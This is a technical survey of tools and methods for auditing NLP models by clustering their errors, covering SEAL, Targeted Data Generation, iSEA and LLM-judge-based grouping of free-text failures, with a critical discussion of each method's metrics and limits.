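# Human-in-the-loop auditing of NLP models with interactive error clusters

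## What error-cluster interfaces are for

An error-cluster interface is software for finding and fixing errors in a language-processing model, called the target model. The software collects inputs that the model got wrong and groups similar ones together. A person, called the auditor, then reads the groups, splits or renames them, adds more examples of the same kind, and retrains the model on the result. Most of the tools and user studies date from 2018 to 2023, when the usual target was a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative".

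### High averages and weak subgroups

Developers test a classifier on texts that people have labelled. They train the model on most of the texts and hold back the rest, usually split into a validation set and a test set. They can use the validation set as often as they like during development, but they save the test set for the final score. Accuracy is the share of held-back texts on which the model's label matches the human one. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) collected nine English tasks of this kind into one benchmark and kept the test labels of four datasets private so that nobody could train on them.

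Accuracy is useful, but as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Beyond Accuracy*, it often overestimates a model's performance because the held-out texts tend to share the biases of the training texts. It is also a single number, so it doesn't show where the mistakes are.

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It examined ALBERT, a small language model, on the task of sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative. The model was 95% accurate overall, but only 90% accurate on 574 reviews of clubs and 85% accurate on 231 reviews of movie theaters. Its error rate was therefore twice as high on clubs as on Yelp reviews in general, and three times as high on movie theaters.

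The arithmetic explains why nobody would notice. Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by size:

$$A = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} A_g$$

Here $N$ is the number of test texts, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, and $A_g$ the accuracy on that group. The standard Yelp test set holds 38,000 reviews, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016). Club reviews make up about 1.5% of a set that size, so a five-point shortfall on them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.08 of a point. The shortfall on movie theaters lowers it by another 0.06. Raising both groups to 95% would add about 52 correct answers out of 38,000. A developer comparing two versions of the model would reasonably treat a difference that small as noise, since drawing a different 38,000 reviews could easily change the score by as much. But for someone who mostly runs the model on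 club reviews, the relevant figure is its 90% accuracy on that group.

Rajani and colleagues also found odder groups. The same model was 83% accurate on 37 reviews of frozen custard and 72% accurate on 11 reviews of waterfront businesses. Hardly anyone would think to test a sentiment model on frozen custard, which is the best argument for letting an algorithm propose the groups. The waterfront figure also shows the danger of relying on small groups, because the model got eight reviews right and three wrong, and one more right answer would have raised its accuracy to 82%.

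### Three recurring tasks

Much of the evidence on these tools comes from three GLUE tasks. The first is sentiment analysis on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which a model classifies sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. The training set has about 67,000 examples. In one sentence from the error clusters in *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023), a reviewer calls a horror movie morose and humorless, then commends its approach to creepiness. The correct label is positive, but the model predicted negative.

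The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) has about 393,000 training sentence pairs, from sources that include fiction, transcribed speech and government reports. The task is to classify whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Some studies merge the last two answers into "does not follow". In one example, the first sentence describes Americans who suspected, during the Cold War, that Communists had infiltrated Washington, and the second states that Communists did infiltrate it. The second sentence does not follow, because the suspicion could have been wrong, but He and colleagues' target model incorrectly answered that it does follow.

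Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has about 364,000 training pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. The task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, meaning they ask the same thing. "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are not duplicates, because "accredited" changes what would count as an answer.

### From errors to clusters to bugs

From here on, an error means a single input on which the model's output is wrong. A mismatch between the output and the label usually indicates an error, but the label can also be wrong. Rajani and colleagues found groups with names such as "terrible food" whose reviews had the opposite label. They looked closer and found that many of the labels were wrong and the model's answers were correct.

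Sorting errors by similarity requires a measure of how far apart two texts are. A language model provides one because it represents each text internally as an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. These numbers work somewhat like map coordinates with many more dimensions, so texts that the model processes in similar ways end up near one another. Rajani and colleagues took their embeddings from the last layer of the target model, just before the step that picks the label, so the distances reflect how that model treats the reviews.

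A clustering algorithm then groups texts with nearby embeddings into clusters. A cluster has no name, and its members may have nothing in common that a person could state. A subgroup, which many papers call a slice, is a set of inputs that someone can describe in words, such as reviews of clubs. Anyone can use that description to decide whether a new review belongs. Much of the auditor's work is getting from a cluster to a subgroup, and the claim the auditor makes along the way ("the model does worse on club reviews") is a hypothesis.

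A cluster's name can easily be the wrong hypothesis about why the model fails. Rajani and colleagues had GPT-3, a large language model, name each cluster, then measured the audited model's accuracy on every review in the evaluation set that fitted the name, which gave the 90% figure. In one club review, labeled negative but classified as positive, the writer remembers free-beer Saturdays and personable bartenders, then blames a change of ownership for what the place has become. The model may have trouble with clubs, or it may have trouble with reviews that praise the past in order to complain about the present, and clubs may attract a lot of those. In a case study with the same model, Rajani and colleagues found that it also did badly on reviews whose writers had expected little and come away pleased, which fits the second explanation at least as well. The explanation the auditor chooses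 determines which examples they add next.

A bug is a repeatable pattern of errors that share a describable feature. A doubled error rate on club reviews is a bug if it holds up on fresh reviews, whereas one misjudged club review is just an error. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck et al., 2021) reports that developers often have to sift through thousands of failures, many of them random one-offs. Distinguishing bugs from one-offs saves a lot of wasted effort, because correcting a pattern should help on unseen inputs as well as the ones already found.

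Researchers disagree about what counts as a "bug" in an NLP model. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) cite one paper that uses the word for mistakes in the program code and another that uses it for especially damaging or inexplicable test errors. They define it themselves as anything that contaminates training or prediction and leads to wrong outputs. They also found that some researchers use "debugging" to mean only finding the cause of a problem, while others include fixing it. In one of their user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failing test as a bug if the tester rated its severity at least 3 on a five-point scale.

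Other studies count each failing input as a bug. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, counted failing inputs per minute. He et al. asked participants to add "bugs" to a cluster, where each bug was one sentence. A claim that a tool finds several times as many bugs may therefore mean that it finds several times as many failing sentences, a large share of which could belong to one pattern.

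### The working loop

Repairing a bug usually involves fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a small set of chosen examples. Training from scratch would be far slower and would need the full dataset every time. Because fine-tuning adjusts the model's current settings, a few dozen well-chosen reviews can change its behaviour. They can also cause unwanted changes elsewhere, so researchers commonly mix in some of the original training data.

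The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Group the errors with a clustering algorithm.
2. Read the groups and name what their members share.
3. Check the name against all texts that fit it, including those the model got right.
4. Add examples of the same kind, with correct labels.
5. Retrain the model on them.
6. Test it again, on the subgroup and on everything else.

For club reviews, step 3 would mean collecting club reviews that weren't used to form the cluster and checking whether the model still does worse on them. In step 4, a second language model inside the tool, the suggestion model, often drafts new inputs for the auditor to accept, correct or discard.

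Few tools cover all six steps. SEAL finds and names the groups but leaves the repair to the developer. Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, AdaTest, starts from a few tests on a topic that the auditor supplies, so it skips clustering and concentrates on the later steps. He et al. combined clustering with those later steps. Ribeiro and Lundberg borrowed their loop from software engineering, where programmers test, fix and test again. They regard the retest as critical because a fix often overshoots and creates new failures. An auditor may repeat the loop several times before the fixes stop creating new failures.

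### Who does the auditing

The auditors are usually the model's developers, who have access to the training data and can retrain the model. But developers do not always know enough about the subject. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a model that classifies medical records, whose developers may need doctors to judge its output. End users can also give feedback after the model is released.

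Red teams (groups inside technology companies whose job is to make a system fail) and paid crowdworkers also conduct audits, and everyday users informally audit widely used systems, according to *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). *WeAudit* (2025) reports that several large technology companies have begun to experiment with audits that involve their users. Tools designed for a particular community and the harms it faces are rarer. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes an attempt to design some with educators in Hawai`i.

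Some experimental evidence supports involving the people whom a model affects. Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 Americans without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, to find harmless political statements that a toxic-comment detection model wrongly flagged. Each participant wrote some statements from their own political side and some while role-playing the other side. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements attributed to their side. Statements that participants had written from their own side passed this check about twice as often as the role-played ones. The panel of judges was small, and politics may be unusually hard to role-play. Still, the result suggests that developers should be wary of relying only on their own imagination to predict what would go wrong for other people.

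### Before these tools, and since

Without error-cluster interfaces, auditors read a random sample of errors or wrote tests by hand. The samples were small. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten published analyses and found that they sampled 50 to 200 errors, frequently less than 5% of the total. Hand-written tests can find only the kinds of failure that someone has already imagined.

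The systems that people audit today mostly write free text instead of choosing a label, which makes errors harder to identify. An auditor can flag a classifier's likely error by comparing two labels, but has to judge whether a written answer is wrong, and then in what way. Rastogi and colleagues had participants use the same tool to audit a sentiment classifier and GPT-3's answers to questions, and added a "Not Sure" button beside "Pass" and "Fail" because auditors could not always tell which applied. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) point out in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that even a plainly wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from a formatting slip, a miscalculation or a flaw in the test itself.

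*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) notes that a language model's overall failure rate does not explain where its errors concentrate. Reading a subset of outputs by hand is still a common and effective remedy, but *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often skip it, partly because it takes time and partly because they rely too heavily on scores. Software now does some of this work, but *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) still calls error analysis the most human-intensive part of evaluating an AI product, since somebody has to read the records of what the system did and write down what went wrong.

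## Grouping errors into clusters

A clustering algorithm sees only the embeddings of the texts, so the choice of embedding determines which texts count as similar. One embedding could group the review that calls a horror movie morose and humorless, then commends its creepiness, with other horror reviews. Another could group it with a review that dismisses a film as one more "estrogen overdose" movie before adding that its writing and acting are a lot better. The second grouping is more useful to an auditor because, although the films have little in common, both reviews insult the film and then praise it, and the target model got both wrong.

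He and colleagues found the pair with Targeted Data Generation (TDG), their system for finding weak clusters and adding examples to them. TDG clusters all the validation texts, including those the model got right, so every cluster has an error rate and the auditors can start with the worst. He and colleagues tried three ways of forming the clusters.

### What to cluster on

General-purpose embeddings come from a separate model, in this case Sentence-BERT, which places sentences with similar meanings close together. It has no information about the task, the target model or the labels, so its clusters tend to follow subject matter. He et al. thought such clusters might still expose distinctions that the target model had failed to learn, but the errors were spread across them more or less at random.

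Clustering texts by the target model's embeddings groups those that the model processes similarly. He et al. took the embeddings from the second-to-last layer, after nearly all of the model's processing but before it outputs a label. If a sentiment model relies too heavily on insults to identify bad reviews, then reviews containing insults should lie close together in that layer, even if they are about different films. On both SST and MNLI, these embeddings produced many clusters with few or no errors and a handful with many errors.

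One-label clusters use the same layer, but all the texts in a cluster must have the same correct label. Texts that lie close together in the second-to-last layer mostly get the same predicted label. If they also share a correct label, the model gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. He and colleagues observed this split, and few clusters mixed errors and successes. The split causes trouble once training starts, although it looks ideal for finding errors.

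Other researchers have had better results from combining a text's content with the model's predictions. In *Discover, Explain, Improve*, Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022) built Edisa, a clustering method with separate weights for the embedding, the predicted probabilities, and the gap between those probabilities and the correct label. Edisa flags the texts in error-prone groups, and they counted how many of these the target model had got wrong. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Edisa flagged 38 sentences, of which 63% were errors. Without the embedding, it flagged 73, of which only 47% were errors. When Hua and colleagues raised the embedding's weight from 0.15 to 1, Edisa flagged only one sentence, which the model had got right. They explain that groups formed mainly by meaning tend to have similar accuracy, so no group stands out as weak. On QNLI, a task about whether a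 sentence answers a question, the same change lowered the share of real errors only from 60% to 59%, although Edisa flagged about a third as many texts.

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, tested the same choice with newer models and no person involved. They clustered the training texts, had a language model write examples for the labels that each cluster lacked, and retrained. They focused on accuracy on the worst of several known subgroups. On tweets about five natural disasters, it was 71.8% when they clustered on general-purpose embeddings and predictions together, 70.0% with embeddings alone, 65.5% with predictions alone and 70.8% with random groups of the same size. Embeddings alone therefore did no better than random groups, which fits He and colleagues' result, and the combination beat random groups by about as much as its score varied between runs. Results were similar on reviews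 of ten companies, with 80.9% for the combination, 80.0% for random groups and 77.7% for embeddings alone. The combination helped more on macro-F1, a score that gives every label equal weight, raising it from 54.3 to 57.6 on the company reviews.

The choice of clustering algorithm mattered less. On all three of Rao and colleagues' classification datasets, worst-subgroup accuracy with k-means, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms, was within 0.6 points of the score with their preferred method. The gaps were larger for finding names in text.

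Some groups are hard to find with any embedding. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal embeddings of Llama 3.1 to recognise which online comments belonged to a subgroup. They took the labels from annotations already in the dataset instead of asking a person. A few hundred labels were enough for subgroups such as comments about women or Christians. For subgroups that depended on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", the classifiers barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Comments about Christians share a vocabulary, but people disagree with all sorts of comments. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, which converts an embedding into a longer list of features that are mostly zero. This raised accuracy on "disagree" from about 80% to 83%. Auditors will probably find shared subject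 matter in clusters more easily than shared tone.

### Whether more examples would help

A cluster with a high error rate can still be a poor choice for adding examples. The model may be unable to learn from such texts, or learning from them may make it less accurate on others. TDG estimates both risks before anyone writes a new example.

To make the estimate, He et al. split each cluster's validation texts into $c_{train}$ for training, $c_{val}$ for measuring the gain, and $c_{test}$, which is held out for the final evaluation. They retrain the target model $M$ on its original training data mixed with $c_{train}$ to produce a new model, $M'$. Giving extra weight to the cluster's existing examples simulates adding new ones that nobody has written yet.

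Generalization in context (GC) is the gain in accuracy on unseen examples from the same cluster:

$$GC(c) = Acc(M', c_{val}) - Acc(M, c_{val})$$

Interference in context (IC) is the loss of accuracy on the original data, $D_{val}$, which is the whole validation set:

$$IC(c) = Acc(M, D_{val}) - Acc(M', D_{val})$$

If $M$ gets 12 of a cluster's 20 held-back texts right and $M'$ gets 15, GC is 15 percentage points. If accuracy on the whole validation set falls from 94% to 93%, IC is one point. A low GC means either that the model already handles the cluster well or that it can't learn it from more examples. A negative IC means training on the cluster improved accuracy on the validation set as a whole. As written, the IC formula slightly understates the loss of accuracy, because $D_{val}$ includes the examples in $c_{train}$ that $M'$ was trained on.

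He and colleagues use these two measures to choose between ways of clustering. For each way, they rank the clusters by error rate, take the top $k$, and average their GC and IC. They then pick the set of clusters, $C_k$, with the largest difference between the averages:

$$C_k^* = \underset{C_k}{\arg\max}\left[\overline{GC}(C_k) - \overline{IC}(C_k)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters the auditors have time to work on. In the experiments, $k$ was two for SST and ten for MNLI.

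### The rule on SST and MNLI

He and colleagues formed 35 clusters on SST and 100 on MNLI. The table gives the clusters' average GC and IC in percentage points, and the difference that the rule maximises.

| Clusters | SST: GC | SST: IC | SST: GC − IC | MNLI: GC | MNLI: IC | MNLI: GC − IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| General-purpose embeddings | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
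| Target model's embeddings | 1.10 | −0.02 | 1.12 | 2.80 | −0.17 | 2.97 |
| Target model's embeddings, one label per cluster | 13.19 | 19.30 | −6.11 | 4.34 | 0.23 | 4.11 |

On SST, the rule picks the target model's embeddings without the one-label restriction, but their margin over general-purpose embeddings is tiny. He and colleagues clustered half of the validation set, which is 436 sentences, so an average cluster has about 12 sentences and a gain of 1.1 points is roughly a seventh of a sentence. Averaging over five runs helps, but a model that is 94% accurate makes only about 27 errors on 436 sentences, and all the weak clusters have to come from those errors.

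Training on the one-label clusters from SST raised accuracy by 13 points on unseen examples from the same cluster and lowered it by 19 points on everything else. He et al. attribute both changes to label imbalance. If a cluster contains only positive reviews that the model misclassified as negative, training on it makes the model predict "positive" more often. This lowers accuracy on negative reviews everywhere. It raises accuracy on the rest of the cluster, where every review is positive, even though the model may have learned nothing about what caused the errors.

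On MNLI, the rule favours the one-label clusters by 4.11 to 2.97, but He and colleagues continued with the unrestricted clusters for both tasks. Their stated reason was that one-label clusters had high interference as well as high generalization, though the interference on MNLI was only 0.23 of a point. In effect, they overrode their own rule because they didn't trust the GC figure.

A better argument for their choice is that the rule treats a point of GC and a point of IC as equal, though they represent very different numbers of texts. GC is a share of one cluster, which on MNLI has about 49 texts on average, while IC is a share of 4,908 texts. One point of GC is therefore about half a text, and one point of IC is about 49 texts. For an average-sized cluster, training on the one-label version gains about two correct answers inside the cluster and loses about 11 across the validation set.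 Training on the unrestricted version gains about one inside the cluster and eight across the validation set. Someone who cares mainly about the subgroup could still reasonably give it extra weight, but the rule counts a text in GC about a hundred times as much as a text in IC, which is a lot.

The low average IC doesn't rule out label imbalance on MNLI either. Eleven lost answers are hard to notice among 4,908, but if they all fell in one neighbouring cluster with the opposite label, they would make up more than a fifth of it. Measuring accuracy on nearby texts with the opposite label would show whether the model had learned a distinction or had only shifted towards one answer.

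It is also unclear which clusters the averages in the table cover. He and colleagues use $k$ for the total number of clusters when they define the averages, but for the number of clusters to work on when they state the selection rule. They report the averages next to cluster numbers of 35 and 100, which are the totals, so the averages most likely cover every cluster. The rule, however, requires averages over only the clusters to work on. On MNLI, nobody was going to work on 90 of the 100 clusters, and a cluster without errors can't have a positive GC. If the ten worst clusters accounted for all of the 2.8-point average, their average GC would be 28 points. The ten worst one-label clusters presumably contain only errors, so both their GC and their IC could be well above the averages in the table. Without separate figures for the ten worst clusters, we can't tell which method the rule would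 have picked on MNLI.

### Inconsistent labels in QQP

On QQP, the question-pair task, every way of clustering produced very high interference. He et al. tried adding examples in a pilot anyway and saw no tangible benefit. When they read the clusters, they found similar pairs with opposite labels. "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" are labeled as not duplicates, but "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" are labeled as duplicates. In both pairs, one question asks whether something is true and the other assumes it is and asks why.

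This would explain the interference. Training on pairs that follow the Deadpool convention pushes the model towards "duplicate" on pairs that follow the other convention, and any new examples would contradict one set of existing labels. He and colleagues concluded that the dataset needed cleaning rather than more data. They based this diagnosis only on reading the pairs, and didn't relabel a sample to check that interference would fall. Their advice is still easy to follow, since an auditor can read a few dozen pairs before spending hours adding more.

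The QQP results also show that finding a weak group doesn't guarantee being able to fix it. Hua and colleagues' Edisa flagged 1,728 question pairs as error-prone for one model, and the model's answer disagreed with the label on 51% of them. Some of those disagreements may be due to wrong labels.

The right way to clean a dataset depends on what is wrong with it. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022), which presents an error-analysis tool for text classifiers, distinguishes accidental mislabelling from examples on which people would disagree and from poorly defined classes. Auditors can relabel or remove individual examples, but a poor definition may require merging or splitting classes. The Deadpool pair looks like a definition problem. Someone has to decide whether a "why" question can duplicate a "whether" question before anyone can relabel such pairs consistently.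 The tool also tags examples whose nearest neighbours have a different label, which might reveal conflicts like this one without retraining.

### SEAL: cluster the worst errors, then name them

TDG has to retrain the target model once per cluster to calculate GC and IC. SEAL, the tool that found the club and movie-theater reviews, needs no retraining and gives the auditor a name for each group straight away. Rajani and colleagues built it to work as follows:

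1. Calculate the target model's loss on every text. Loss is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability.
2. Keep the texts with the highest loss, typically the top 2%. The auditor can move this threshold with a slider.
3. Cluster them with k-means++, a version of k-means with better starting points, on embeddings from the model's final hidden layer. The number of clusters is about $\sqrt{n/2}$ for $n$ texts.
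4. Split large clusters until each has fewer than 25 texts.
5. Give the texts in each cluster to GPT-3 and ask for a short, precise label.

On a Yelp test set of 38,000 reviews, the top 2% would be 760 reviews, which the formula would divide into about 19 clusters of 40. Forty reviews per cluster is too many for the naming step. Rajani and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave larger groups generic names such as "restaurant reviews", so they added the splitting. When a group's name was still obscure, they also had an image generator illustrate it, for example to show an auditor what a waterfront business in Phoenix might look like.

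SEAL suits an auditor with a large evaluation set and no idea where to start. Its clusters consist almost entirely of examples the model did badly on. This saves reading time, but with so few successes, the auditor can't calculate an error rate from the clusters. Twenty club reviews in one cluster may mean that the model does badly on club reviews, or just that the dataset has a lot of them. To find out which, Rajani and colleagues had to go back to the full evaluation set.

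A name can also suggest the wrong cause, as it may have done with the club reviews, and SEAL's prompt adds to the risk by asking GPT-3 for a label based on "topics or concepts". In the case study with reviewers who had expected little and come away pleased, the user noticed the pattern without GPT-3's names, by reading the highest-loss reviews and then trying different numbers of clusters. Another cluster was named "Terrible dry cleaners in Phoenix", but of the three reviews that Rajani and colleagues print from it, one is about dry cleaning, one about a bar and one about a bead shop. They left generic names out of their table of weak groups and kept specific ones, so the table shows SEAL at its best.

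They also proved that the names should stay nearly the same when a few texts in the evaluation set change. The proof assumes that the clustering algorithm finds the best possible solution, which k-means++ doesn't guarantee. An auditor would learn more about whether a cluster is stable by running SEAL again on a different sample.

### iSEA: start from a description

SEAL's order of work, in which clustering comes first and description second, is common enough to have a name. *HiBug2* (2025), a study of image models, calls such methods "slice-then-tag". Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022), in *iSEA*, object that a description added afterwards only approximates the group. Their tool starts with descriptions and looks for those that pick out many errors:

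1. List the words and phrases of up to three words in the texts, along with general features such as length.
2. Train a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, to predict which texts the target model gets wrong. Keep only the words and phrases that the trees found useful, usually fewer than 500.
3. Measure the error rate on the texts that contain each word, or a combination of words. Keep the rules that cover at least 5% of the texts and have an above-average error rate.
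4. Test whether each difference could be due to chance.
5. Show the rules to the auditor, who can edit them, write new ones, or combine words such as "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy" into a concept and see its error rate.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical developer who trained a model on MNLI's government texts and tested it on the travel texts, where accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. One of the rules with the highest error rates was that the text contains "island". Only 15 training examples contained the word, so unfamiliar material was a likely cause. The developer then read the errors. In one, the model apparently lacked the information that Milos is not in Africa. In another, it failed to connect a financial center with banks, although "financial" appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data. The rule therefore helped the developer find a useful set of errors,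 but the word "island" did not explain all of them.

Such a rule is exact, so anyone can apply "contains island" to new texts and get the same subgroup, whereas two people could easily disagree about whether a review fits "reviews of clubs". The auditor can also change one condition and immediately see how the error rate changes.

Rules made of a word or two can't express many of the patterns that matter. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "This is not her best work", which shares most of its words with a sentence of high praise. Such rules also couldn't capture reviews that insult a film before praising it, a pattern that TDG found. The auditor can add features such as the number of adjectives, but someone has to think of them first.

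The 5% minimum also excludes many of the rare subgroups that error clusters are good at finding. SEAL's club reviews would fall well short of it on the standard Yelp test set, and He and colleagues' ten weakest MNLI clusters averaged 88 texts out of 4,908, or 1.8%. An auditor could reasonably lower the threshold on a large test set, but more rules would then look significant by chance, since 500 words form nearly 125,000 possible pairs to test.

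The evidence that iSEA helps people is limited to 45-minute interviews with three engineers, all from one company. They used it to analyse a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Two named the list of rules among the most useful features, and two borrowed words from it when they built their own concepts. One found some rules hard to interpret, such as those about prepositions. All three spent most of their time reading the tweets, and two suspected that some of the labels were wrong.

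Later work has tried to make the list of rules shorter and easier to handle. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) searches for combinations of words that separate a model's errors from its correct answers. It keeps the set of patterns that describes the data most compactly, which removes patterns that largely repeat one another. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) leaves more of that choice to the user, who can re-rank subgroups by error rate or by how much of the data they cover, test alternative versions of a rule, and see on a map which subgroups overlap.

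## Grouping the failures of models that write free text

A model that writes free text can fail on two similar prompts for unrelated reasons. Chirkova and colleagues collected failures on grade-school word problems. On one problem, the model calculated a distance of 1,500 feet when the answer was 1,200. On another, it found the right amount of money but wrote it with ".00" at the end, and the scoring program rejected it because it didn't exactly match the reference answer. Clustering by prompt embeddings might well group the two problems together, since both are short arithmetic stories. But better arithmetic would fix only the first failure, because the second needs a better scoring program.

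A single response can also fail in more than one way. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to solve $a^3+b^3+c^3=2001$ in positive integers. The model found that 10, 10 and 1 work in any order, but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer. Its reasoning was also incomplete, because it stopped searching after trying 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number and never ruled out 9.

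Many tasks also have no single right answer. If the task is to rewrite an insulting sentence politely without changing its meaning, dozens of rewrites would be acceptable, so somebody has to read each response to judge it.

### Grouping diagnoses instead of prompts

Recent systems use a language model, the judging model, to do this reading. It writes a short diagnosis of each failure, and the system groups the diagnoses:

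1. Select the failed responses, using either the task's own metric or a score from the judging model.
2. Give the judging model the prompt, the response and any reference answer, and ask what went wrong.
3. Merge the diagnoses into a list of categories, each with a name and a description.
4. Assign each failure to a category and count the failures in each.

Chirkova and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the steps after selection. On the politeness task, GPT-4o's largest categories were responses that were still toxic (12), had switched language (six), had changed the meaning (five) or had added commentary (four). A developer could act on that list without reading every response.

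Unlike a subgroup such as "reviews of clubs", a category such as "switched language" describes outputs that have already failed. The auditor can count these outputs but can't use the category to calculate an error rate or identify which new prompts are at risk.

The systems diagnose failures differently. Chirkova and colleagues ask for the one most important issue, which may lie anywhere, including in the question or the metric. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' system, ErrorMap, the judging model fills in a form. It is given up to three correct responses from other models, lists what a correct answer requires, and checks the failed response against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then names the first major error, on the theory that later mistakes often follow from it. For the equation, the form recorded both the unfinished search and the missing solutions, but the model titled the error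 "Incomplete solution set", and ErrorMap groups failures by title alone. The example therefore illustrates the category "Missing Required Element", and the totals don't count the unfinished search.

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) allows several issues per response. A judging model scores each response and writes a critique, with or without a reference answer, and the system matches the critique to every issue that applies. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found issues in 21.6% of the answers that Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, gave to grade-school math problems. The shares for the individual issues add up to 47.3%, so a flagged answer had about 2.2 issues on average. Fixing the most common issue, calculation errors, might therefore leave many of the same answers wrong.

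Allowing several labels per failure can also make a list of categories look more complete than it is. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the judging model picks one or more codes from a fixed list and can write its own if none fits. It wrote its own for fewer than 0.5% of the failed runs, but it was told to include any code that even partially matched, which left little reason to add a new one.

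### How a wrong diagnosis misplaces a failure

Chirkova and colleagues report a failure from a set of factual questions in Russian. The scoring program accepts a response if it contains a reference answer word for word. Here the reference answer was Cristiano Ronaldo's name in Russian, but the target model wrote it in English, so the program found no match. The model also added some information about Instagram's own account. The human annotator attributed the failure to the name being in the wrong language.

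The extra information about Instagram, which GPT-4o gave as the reason for the failure, can't have caused it, because adding text to a response doesn't remove the reference answer. As Chirkova and colleagues point out, extra text can only make a match more likely.

The failure belongs in "Language Mismatch Error", a category in GPT-4o's report on this dataset. But the grouping step receives only the diagnosis, without the response. A diagnosis about extra information fits much better in "Non-Canonical Output Error", which covers responses with extraneous words and is the largest category in the report, with seven failures. A developer who saw this might tell the model to answer more briefly. The model would then leave out Instagram's account but still fail, because it would still write Ronaldo's name in English.

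The same report includes a "Partial Match Error" category with two failures, described as responses that contain the correct answer within a longer text. The scoring program accepts such responses, so this category can't describe a real cause of failure. An auditor could discover this by comparing the description with the definition of the metric, without opening any responses.

A second judging model wouldn't necessarily have caught the mistake. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model from a different company, also attributed the failure to unnecessary details about Instagram. Two models that agree on a diagnosis may both have produced the same plausible but wrong explanation.

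### Building the list one case at a time or in batches

Chirkova and colleagues build their list of categories one case at a time. They give the model the current categories and one new diagnosis, and it either picks a category that fits or writes a name and description for a new one. They prompt it to reuse a category only if it is really sure, and to keep new ones specific but general enough to cover other cases.

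This method is simple and the counts always add up. However, the order of the cases matters, because a failure stays in its assigned category even if a better one appears later. The method also doesn't merge overlapping categories. For example, the report on the Russian questions has separate categories for spelling discrepancies and for name variations with extra context, and a misspelled name could go in either.

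ErrorMap works in batches of up to 500 diagnosis titles. The model drafts categories from the first batch, then revises them with each later batch. It can rename, merge or remove categories at any point, with a limit of 25 categories, and a final pass checks for overlap. Because the categories keep changing, ErrorMap assigns failures only after the list is finished. CLEAR similarly drafts issues from up to 150 summarised critiques, removes duplicates, and then matches every critique to the final list of 3 to 15 issues.

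*Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses a compromise. The model sees new diagnoses in batches, but it must keep every existing category word for word and may add one only when none fits. This rule keeps earlier assignments valid, but it also preserves any badly drawn categories from the first batch. The run produced 8 categories with 56 subcategories.

Chirkova and colleagues compared their method with putting all the diagnoses into a single prompt. They measured agreement with a human grouping by the adjusted Rand index (ARI):

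$$ARI = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]}$$

Here $R$ is the share of pairs of failures on which the two groupings agree, either putting both failures in one group or separating them. $E[R]$ is the share expected by chance for groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1. If two groupings agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 75%, the ARI is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

| Grouping method | Real failures | Synthetic diagnoses |
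|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one case at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one case at a time | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, single prompt | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one case at a time | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, single prompt | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means on embeddings of the diagnoses | 0.05 | 0.44 |

For the synthetic test, GPT-4o reworded each of a set of chosen issues many times, so the correct grouping was known. Grouping cases one at a time helped the small model a lot. It also helped with larger datasets, since GPT-4o's score with a single prompt fell from 1 on 100 diagnoses to 0.05 on 1,000. With Gemini, the single prompt was better on both kinds of data. Newer models handle long prompts better, so grouping one at a time probably has less of an advantage now. The comparison also leaves out revising a list batch by batch, so it doesn't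 show whether ErrorMap's method is better.

The scores on real failures are more worrying, with no method above 0.17. A low ARI doesn't always mean a bad grouping. On a pizza-ordering task, GPT-4o merged the annotator's "wrong topping" and "wrong variables" into one category, which a developer might find just as useful. Still, a model's categories usually won't match the user's own.

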